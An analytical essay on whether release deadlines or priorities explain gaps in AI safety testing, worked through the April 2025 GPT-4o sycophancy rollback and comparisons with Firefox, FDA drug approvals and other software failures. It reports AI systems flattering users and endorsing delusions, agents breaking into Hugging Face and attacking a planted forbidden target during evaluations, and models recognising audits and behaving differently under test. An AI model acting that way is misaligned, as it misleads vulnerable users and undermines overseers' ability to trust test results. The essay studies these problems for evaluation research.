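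None of the tests in the table follows a real person for weeks. The nearest substitute is a simulated user, a program that plays someone in distress and adapts its messages to the model's answers. It can produce a long conversation in minutes, so it can be run before almost any deadline, and it may reveal problems that appear only after many exchanges. But it can't show whether the model's answers make a real person lonelier, disrupt their sleep or lead them to see less of their friends.

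The scoring also affects what such a test can detect. For these simulations, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. If one reply in a 40-reply conversation encourages suicide, 97.5% of the replies still comply. OpenAI scores its tests of repeated jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) more strictly. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help across a set number of attacks. Someone judging a wellbeing result therefore needs to know what share of conversations contained at least one harmful reply.

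OpenAI found that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. The improvement is useful to know about, but establishing that Astra is good enough would require a pass mark.

In one outside evaluation, simulated conversations averaged roughly 20 messages, about ten from each side. Transluce published the results in August 2026, covering more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages between simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. The users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as role-play about suicide. The models were released from May 2024 to July 2026, so for many of them the results came long after launch.

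### When more time would not help

Deadlines do not explain everything in the table. Anthropic ran its biology exercise before release even though the exercise needed human participants, including experts on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

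A company can fit human participants into a short testing window if their task takes only two working days and the company has arranged their participation in advance. The biology threshold gave Anthropic a reason to make those arrangements. The threshold may be vague, though. Mowshowitz complains that it is unclear what result would have crossed it, and describes the final judgements as a matter of "vibes".

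Tests may be missing because companies have other priorities, have little incentive to look for certain harms, or don't know how to measure them, rather than because of a deadline. If so, companies given more time before release would mostly run more of the same tests.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion supports the claim about priorities. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. For GPT-4o's voice features, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people to see whether the model could shift their political opinions, and followed up a week later to see whether the effect had lasted. The study may have benefited from extra time, since the company had delayed some of those features, but the framework's tracking of persuasion also gave staff a reason to run it.

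In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, saying that it did not fit the new criteria and that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It planned to deal with them through its ban on political manipulation, further study, and investigations of misuse. It did not cite a lack of testing time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card still has the same three categories as the April 2025 rules. A company can study a harm outside its formal framework, but persuasion no longer has the written threshold that would have protected its tests from a deadline.

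Companies can also build new tests within a single release cycle when they have a strong reason to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By early September, OpenAI had developed a test for similar behaviour. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the evaluation system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. After it had finished training Astra, OpenAI built two other tests of whether the model respected restrictions. All three tests were automated and used short tasks, so they were much easier to fit into the schedule than a study of users.

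The October 2025 tests that exposed GPT-5's shortfall on emotional reliance suggest the same thing. They included a new set on mental health, and OpenAI scored the August version at 27% on it and the October version at 93%. On conversations about self-harm intent, which were not among the new sets, the August version had already scored 87%. The sets differ in difficulty, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the same August release date applied to all three harms, and the model did far worse on emotional reliance and mental health, for which OpenAI had not yet made these tests.

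Building a good test takes far more specialist work than using one. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench, a public set of realistic mental health conversations, with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies, which left a gap in knowledge about everyday conversations. The company published the test on 23 September, and its system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, already included a section on it. OpenAI may have been using the test internally for months, so those two weeks don't show how quickly it would adopt an outsider's test. They are still consistent with the idea that deciding to build a test and building it are the slow part.

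Incentives are harder to establish from system cards. Testing for a new harm costs money, and a bad result gives critics and litigants something to quote. A company may also hesitate to examine a feature that keeps people using its product. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, which made Transluce's simulations more realistic. This suggests that the two companies were not trying to avoid all knowledge of these harms.

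Missing science also limits what tests can show. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use. This is partly because a test covers a limited set of situations, while people use a model for purposes nobody anticipated. The product tested can also differ from the one people use. Most evaluators use developer interfaces, while most people use apps. Transluce studied how the two differ, and needed special access from the companies to do it.

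Models have also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, its reviewing system found evidence in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice (cheema, 2026). The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema says in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

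Repeating the same audits for an extra month would reduce the error that comes from chance, because a larger sample gives a more precise average. But if the model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, the extra runs would only give a more precise estimate of its behaviour under test. More time would solve this problem only if researchers used it to invent a better method, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take.

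### Telling the two explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be a dated test plan that shows which tests the team wanted to run before managers set the release date, and why it later dropped any of them. If a plan from March includes a four-week study of users, and someone removed it in May when managers moved the launch earlier, the deadline removed the test. If no version of the plan mentions such a study, it is probably missing for another reason. Companies rarely publish these plans, but outside assessors working on site or lawyers in a court case may be able to get them.

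Testing after release also helps show whether a deadline removed a test. A team that dropped a valuable test for lack of time has a reason to run it in the following months. If the company releases several more models over a year and still hasn't run the test, lack of time before the first launch no longer convincingly explains the omission. The company may not consider the harm important, or may not know how to test for it. Anyone can look for the test in later system cards, but a test missing from a card may still have been run.

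Comparing short and long testing windows would be better still. If teams with more time add tests for new harms, deadlines were probably keeping those tests out. If they repeat their usual tests, the cause is more likely to be priorities or missing methods. The best cases would be launches that were delayed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing power. A company that delays a launch over safety concerns has changed its priorities as well as its schedule, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Researchers have used changes in release or review schedules to study software faults in Firefox and safety problems with medicines.

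The two explanations can also both be true. A team that goes straight from one launch to the next may never have a free month to build a new test. After two years, the team looks uninterested in the missing test, even though a series of deadlines prevented it. Records of how staff spent their time between launches would help show whether this happened. If several people had months set aside for new evaluations and chose other harms, the company made a choice about priorities. If everyone spent those months preparing the usual tests for the next model, an extra week before any one launch would probably have made little difference, though having fewer launches might have made a large one.

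## A worked case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a good case for testing the deadline explanation because there are two detailed accounts of it. OpenAI published one on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) wrote the other, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times.

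### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. The offline tests of behaviour also "generally looked good", but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, so flattery did not lower a candidate's score.

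The company then A/B tested the remaining candidates on some users. Staff came to call one version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the length of the test, but it must have lasted more than a day to measure whether users came back daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also did a vibe check on HH. One member said HH felt off. It went too far to keep a conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

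OpenAI gave a milder account, in which some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. The difference matters because managers can dismiss a vague feeling more easily than a named fault, especially one the model was supposed to avoid under OpenAI's own Model Spec.

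OpenAI launched HH anyway, citing the positive signals from users who had tried it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. That Friday, chief executive Sam Altman agreed with a user who complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025).

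OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback for the next two days, while users posted examples of their own. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". Other examples were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, cites a user who reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

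Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives along with a user's messages. This was quick but could only reduce the problem. The next day, the company began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

### Why training and testing both favoured flattery

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

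R = (1 − w)P + wU

where P is its score on the primary signal, U its score on user feedback, and w the share of the total that user feedback makes up. A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With no weight on user feedback, the frank answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With w at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and it wins whenever w is above one third. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights. But training repeats such comparisons over a great many prompts, so the model can learn to flatter even though nobody set out to reward flattery.

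OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when staff tried it alone. The company found that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If the system message had been the whole cause, replacing it on Sunday should have been enough. It might not have been, because former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a prompt can't simply switch it off (The Decoder, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH also blamed the importance given to exchanges that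 users liked. User feedback is therefore the best-supported explanation, though probably not a complete one.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether people approved of the model's answers, which was much the same thing the new reward had encouraged. A more flattering candidate would tend to do better on both the reward and the test. Choosing the top scorer from a handful of candidates selected further for approval.

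Return visits had a similar weakness, since users who are growing dependent also come back. OpenAI already had some reason for caution about heavy use, because in March 2025 it had published research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more, but the finding does make frequent use a poor sign that a model is good for someone.

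A comment quoted by Fortune suggested that flattery probably wins a side-by-side comparison but annoys people when it is constant. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use changes over time. A longer A/B test might have detected the annoyance, but it would have been less useful for detecting harm to users who kept enjoying the praise.

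### The version that came back

The rollback restored GG, the version OpenAI had released on 27 March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", but Altman had written on Sunday that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates, which included GG, had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding, and that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further.

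Later measurements support Altman's remark. The release notes list no newer GPT-4o model after the rollback, so GG was probably still the model in use when OpenAI compared GPT-4o with its successor that August. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scores 0.145 on an offline sycophancy test where lower is better, and the main GPT-5 chat model scores 0.052. GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than its successor, though the scores don't measure how much harm that did.

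HH was in general use for about four days. GG was the default for the four weeks before HH and for about 100 days after it, until GPT-5 began to replace GG on 7 August. HH can therefore account for only a small part of the harm some users suffered over months that year.

The problem may also have begun before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them better than anyone ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes replies from 12 and 23 March 2025 that endorsed a man's belief that he was "the son of man". These are one side's allegations about one user, but if the quotations are accurate, some version of GPT-4o was reinforcing delusions before GG existed. Comparing HH only with GG would then have understated the problem, because GG was itself a poor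 standard.

### Was there too little time?

Neither OpenAI's account nor the New York Times investigation mentions a compressed schedule for HH. The best evidence that time mattered is Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations and concluded it had to speed up. OpenAI had also researched emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's habit of reflecting users back to themselves, but its launch process included neither. If OpenAI had held HH back until the sycophancy test was ready, the test might well have caught the fault.

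The rest of the evidence for a deadline is circumstantial. Georgetown Law's brief places the update among a run of hurried releases, including GPT-4.1, which came out on 14 April before its safety report. It also cites that month's Financial Times report on shorter safety testing. But a general habit of hurrying doesn't show that anyone hurried HH. The brief itself lists as open questions how the update was approved and who authorised it.

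Lawsuits add little so far. The Lines complaint repeats the one-week figure, which concerns GPT-4o's original launch, not this update. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Their complaints allege insufficient safety testing between releases and the use of sycophancy to raise engagement, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Those claims concern OpenAI's general conduct, and no court has tested them yet. The subpoena that 42 attorneys general served in June 2026 is a more promising source. It demands records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), and those records could include a dated test plan for HH.

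OpenAI had a long time to build the missing test, which counts against the deadline explanation. A researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI had itself discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The April update was the latest of five major updates in a year, so the company had several earlier chances to add a test. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, draws the same conclusion in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, where he writes that the company "hadn't run the right tests".

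GG is another reason to doubt that a few more days of testing would have been enough. Hundreds of millions of people had used it for four weeks by the time HH came out, far longer than any plausible extension of HH's testing. The March emails had reached OpenAI's leaders, who asked staff to look into them. But the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no suitable measurement despite having plenty of time.

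A related proposal also stalled for reasons other than time. After the study with MIT, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed and was revived only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

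Extra days would have helped if OpenAI had used them to investigate what Model Behavior had noticed. Staff could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea or describes a delusion, run HH and GG on them, and counted the replies from each that endorsed the idea or delusion. That would have taken perhaps two or three days. A long trial was unnecessary because HH's flattery was obvious in single replies, and users spotted it within a day. More days of the same A/B test could instead have strengthened the case for launch by measuring more precisely how much users liked HH.

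A quick test of single replies would still have missed much of the sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a study of sycophancy in longer conversations, tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios and found that 94% of the cited failures came after the first reply. Simulated conversations could cover those later replies if testers chose to write them.

Even a perfect test would have needed someone willing to act on the result. OpenAI's experts raised doubts before the launch, but the company had no rule that gave their warning enough weight.

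### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI described its remedies in both of its explanations. Outsiders can easily check some of them, but others concern internal decisions that leave little public evidence.

| Promise | What is known of its adoption |
|---|---|
| Approve behaviour explicitly for each launch, and treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking it | GPT-5's card reports sycophancy scores but no pass mark; use as a blocking test unconfirmed |
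| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | Unconfirmed |
| Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight | Unconfirmed |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Done for sycophancy by August 2025 |
| Test more fully whether models follow the Model Spec | Partly done: sycophancy tests by August 2025 and emotional reliance tests by October |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Mixed: some June 2025 notes give limitations, but notes for four updates to the "Instant" chat models in 2026 do not |
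| Give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback | Unconfirmed |
| Steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy | Done: OpenAI adjusted GPT-4o's prompt and used a sycophancy score in training GPT-5 |
| Let users choose between default personalities | Done by November 2025 |

When Georgetown Law reviewed OpenAI's promises on 30 July 2025, the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The GPT-5 card supplied some of the detail eight days later. OpenAI had scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. It also checked a random sample of replies for sycophancy in early A/B tests. By its own figures, sycophancy was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users than with GPT-4o. These checks fixed a weakness in the HH trial, which had measured whether users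 liked the model but not whether it was flattering them.

In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, prompted by automated monitoring rather than public complaints. The monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This is encouraging for faults the monitoring already covers, but a flattering reply may contain nothing that a content filter would flag.

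Outside studies from 2026 suggest that sycophancy is still common but not growing. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined 102 models from 17 companies, counting how many considerations in each model's first reply supported or opposed the user's initial leaning. It found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. However, *FIGS* found the fewest failures in first replies, and all eight models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were often sycophantic over longer conversations.

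*FIGS* also found that the obvious remedy, a system prompt telling models to put accuracy first, reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made them worse on 110 scenarios that check whether a model can still give support when it is warranted. Astra's failure rate on those scenarios rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A company that blocks launches over sycophancy could therefore approve a model that is too cold with people who need support, unless it also tests for that.

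## What deadlines did to testing in other software and in drug approval

The Firefox web browser and US drug approval both changed their schedules on known dates, so researchers could compare what happened before and after. These comparisons are better evidence of what deadlines usually do to testing than a single withdrawn update is. AI companies publish too little about their schedules for anyone to compare many launches.

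### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Mozilla released a major version of Firefox about once a year until March 2011, then switched to one every six weeks to compete with Google Chrome. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, examined how the switch affected Mozilla's mostly manual testing. Each test listed steps for a person to follow, such as pressing the Back button twice, and the expected result. The records cover 312,502 runs of 1,547 tests between 2006 and 2012.

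| Measure | Yearly versions | Six-week versions |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Different tests run on one version | Almost 1,100 for version 4 | 270 for version 5, falling to 100 for version 12 |
| People who ran tests, all versions together | 6,010 | 105 |
| Operating systems tested | 12 to 17 | 9 for most versions |
| Overlap between the tests run on successive releases (0 is chance, 1 is identical) | 0.77 | 0.98 |

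Testers ran more tests each day but checked far fewer parts of the browser, and they largely repeated the same tests from one release to the next. For most of the six-week versions, the team reached 90% of the final range of tests within a week, so it decided early what to leave out.

A Mozilla quality engineer told the researchers that the team had "cut the fat" and concentrated on areas prone to failure. The engineer saw this as the new schedule's greatest strength, because staff could examine a few areas in depth. But Mozilla found it harder to build a large and varied community of volunteer testers. It often heard about problems only after release, in effect "turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

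The drop from almost 1,100 tests to 100 overstates the loss. The yearly versions had much longer to accumulate tests, and the number of distinct tests per day hardly changed. Mozilla had also moved some tests, including those for different languages, to automated tools outside the database. But when Mäntylä and colleagues adjusted for the length of each release cycle and for changes in the project over time, the six-week versions had fewer distinct tests and testers per day. The rise in daily test runs came entirely from the shorter cycles.

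Narrower testing did not make Firefox obviously worse. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) found no significant rise in the bugs users met after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. But the browser crashed sooner after people started using it, and Mozilla fixed a smaller proportion of the reported bugs. *Rapid releases and crashes*, a blog post by someone who worked on Firefox, gives 1.6 crashes per 100 daily users for version 4.0.1, 1.4 for version 5.0.1 and 1.6 for version 6. Robert Kaiser warned in a comment on the post that these rates are shaky and also reflect things like the spread of malware.

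Quality probably held steady partly because Mozilla tested each version for much longer than the six weeks between releases. Every version spent six weeks in each of three channels before its general release. By Mozilla's estimates, about 100,000 people used the first channel, 1 million the second and 10 million the third. According to the blog post, 12 of those weeks were solely for making the version stable. Short cycles also made it easier to postpone a feature, because developers who missed one release had to wait only six weeks for the next. An AI company could likewise release a model every month and still test each one for three months before release, as long as it tested several at once.

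### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. For two decades before 1992, it had no time limit for these reviews. Under a law passed that year, drug companies paid fees that let the agency hire more staff, and in return the FDA had to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones, and the standard deadline fell to ten months after 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

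In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes but said the FDA's own records also contained errors, and he stood by the conclusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* gives the corrected figures: 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

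*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a longer follow-up, first checked whether the deadlines had changed the FDA's timing. It estimated, for each month of a review, the rate at which the agency approved drugs that were still waiting. For priority drugs, the rate rose eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth, when the deadline came, and by the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Reviews from before the deadlines had no such peak. When the limit for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the surge in approvals moved with it. This is strong evidence that the deadlines caused the timing of approvals, rather than some natural rhythm of the work.

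The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. But the standard errors imply wide 95% confidence intervals, roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the study is much stronger evidence that safety problems increased than of how large the increase was.

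*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) found a smaller effect using a broader measure of harm that also counted FDA safety communications. Among 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Two other papers, including the FDA's 2008 reply, challenge how robust the original finding is.

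The link could exist even if nobody rushed. A drug with worrying trial results may raise more questions, take longer to review and still be under discussion as the deadline approaches, and such drugs would have more safety problems later anyway. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, probably because many of them were easy cases, so a short review was not in itself a sign of danger. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs with similar characteristics to reduce the effect of such differences, but acknowledge that no comparison of this kind can remove it.

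The researchers also looked at which parts of the review the deadlines had cut short. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector, FDA staff worried most about the end of the review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the wording of drug labels. After the deadlines were introduced, the FDA was less likely to take a drug to an advisory committee before approving it. This may have been especially true of drugs approved close to a deadline, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. If this explanation is right, the deadlines reduced the time for discussing evidence and warning doctors but didn't affect the trials themselves. OpenAI's preparedness team expected similar time pressure before the launch of GPT-4o.

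Regulators also seem to rush to meet dates that nobody has imposed on them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals in the United States, European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. Formal deadlines can't explain this pattern because they run from the day a company applies. An annual quota is also an unlikely explanation, at least in the United States, where the FDA reports its output for a year ending in September.

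Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had more reported adverse effects, including deaths, even though those approved in December were no more novel or complex than others. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were rushing to finish pending reviews. They roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner, so the figure does not show that slower approval would have been better overall. For AI, the finding suggests that moving a launch away from a conference or a competitor's announcement may not remove the pressure to rush, because staff can feel the same pressure at the end of a quarter or before a holiday.

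### Why people take shortcuts instead of asking for time

Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, used game theory to work out when software developers who are running late would quietly do less instead of asking for more time. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) retells one of Austin's examples, in which developers were late with software for a new factory. They took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their part in it had become less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

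In the model, two developers each receive a deadline that is unrealistic with probability p. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can deliver good work late or take a shortcut that the manager can't detect. A developer who is late while the other is on time suffers career damage C. A single shortcut harms the company's reputation, and each developer's share of that harm is Q, which is smaller than C.

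Suppose the other developer never takes shortcuts. That developer will then be on time only if their own deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − p. Admitting a delay therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, while a shortcut costs Q. Honesty is at least as good a choice when

(1 − p)C ≤ Q, or p ≥ 1 − Q/C.

With C at 4 and Q at 2, the threshold is 0.5. If 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, the developer loses 2.4 by admitting a delay and 2 by taking a shortcut, and so takes the shortcut. If 90% are unrealistic, the developer loses only 0.4 by admitting a delay, because the other developer is probably late too, and so admits it. Austin concluded that managers could eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines so aggressively that missing them became normal.

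But if the other developer takes shortcuts, that developer is always on time, and anyone who admits a delay incurs the full C. A shortcut is then the better choice no matter how common unrealistic deadlines are. Above the threshold, a team can therefore settle into either honesty or universal shortcuts, and the model alone does not determine which.

Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested the prediction on German students whose pay depended on their choices. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between the two options over 48 rounds. They took shortcuts on 75% of the unrealistic deadlines when 40% of all deadlines were unrealistic, but on only 21% when 90% were. In the second experiment, 124 students did real web-programming tasks, and the same increase in unrealistic deadlines reduced shortcuts from 58% of those deadlines to 40%.

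Basten and colleagues see these results as supporting Austin's model. But a manager cares about the total number of shortcuts, and tighter schedules create more occasions to take them. Across all deadlines, including realistic ones, shortcuts fell from 30% to 19% in the first experiment but rose from 26% to 36% in the second, which was closer to real work. Constant pressure therefore seems a poor way to protect quality.

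In the formula, lowering C also lowers the threshold, which suggests a gentler remedy. An AI company could lower C by treating a tester's request for another week as routine. Otherwise, a tester who is short of time may skip a repeat run or report a pass based on little evidence, and managers may never find out.

Research on time pressure in general has found mixed effects. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity but lower quality. The pressure usually came from mistaken estimates of how much work a project would take. Basten and colleagues cite studies of software development that found no effect or a positive one, and others in which performance was best under moderate pressure. Moderate pressure is most likely to be harmless when the work is routine,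 such as running a fixed set of prompts overnight, and is riskier when a tester has to decide whether to investigate a strange result.

### HealthCare.gov and CrowdStrike

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013, the first day people could apply for coverage under a new law. The site broke down almost at once. Only six people enrolled that day, according to officials' notes that a congressional committee later released.

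That month, contractors told Congress that tests of the whole system had begun only in the last two weeks before the launch. One said that months would have been better. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2014 that the agency in charge had delayed its review of the site's readiness from March to September 2013, then launched the site without verifying that it met its performance requirements.

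The fixed date was a direct cause of this failure. Testers can't try a whole system until all its parts exist, so every earlier delay took time away from the final tests. But the government had had more than three years to prepare since passing the law in March 2010, and the Accountability Office also blamed poor planning and oversight. An extra month in September 2013 would have helped a great deal, but better management could have made that time available much earlier.

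The CrowdStrike failure had a different cause. On 19 July 2024, the company sent a faulty update for its security software to customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed needed repair by hand.

CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, traced the crash to an update that relied on 21 input values when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier tests missed the problem because they accepted anything in the 21st position, and the program that checked updates also had a bug. CrowdStrike sent this kind of update to all customers at once, although they could choose to delay new versions of the main software.

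Nothing in CrowdStrike's account points to a launch deadline. Security companies have a reason to send such updates quickly, since attackers move fast, but a better test would have taken only minutes. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An hour's wait would not catch a harm that takes three months to appear.

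### How much of this applies to AI

The Firefox study of test coverage probably applies well to AI testing, because it concerns how teams choose tests when releases come quickly. AI testers must also choose between checking many things once and a few things thoroughly. They too have reason to favour whatever failed last time, which makes it easy to leave out a harm that has never caused trouble before.

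Firefox's steady quality is not good reason for comfort about chatbots. A browser crash is obvious to the user, and software can report it automatically, so Mozilla could narrow its tests and rely on millions of early users to reveal what it had missed. Chatbot users may welcome a harmful answer instead of reporting it. Wide use of GG, the GPT-4o version from before the withdrawn update, did not lead OpenAI to measure that version's faults.

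Drug review is a closer comparison for slow harms, but its deadlines limit how long reviewers have to study the evidence, while AI deadlines usually limit how long testers have to gather it. By the time a company applies to the FDA, it has typically spent five to ten years testing the drug on people. The drug studies therefore can't show how much an AI company misses when nobody has used its model for more than a few weeks.

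Even after long trials, problems with drugs can take years to emerge. For the drugs that Downing and colleagues studied, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*. Heart risks led to the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx five years after its approval. Two more months of review could have helped only where signs of harm were already in the trial data. A drug stays the same while evidence builds up, but OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that a harm that began under one version could easily appear under the next.

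Drug regulators and AI companies may be most alike in their incentives. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the penalty is quick and certain. The consequences of a poor decision are uncertain, hard to measure and slow to arrive, if they arrive at all. An executive deciding whether to delay an AI model faces much the same imbalance.

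## Calculating which harms a test can detect

A planner who wants more testing time can estimate what the extra days would achieve. The calculation uses three quantities: N, the number of people who use the model during the test; p, the share of them it would eventually harm; and F(t), the share of those cases that someone could see by day t. The expected number of cases visible by day t is N × p × F(t).

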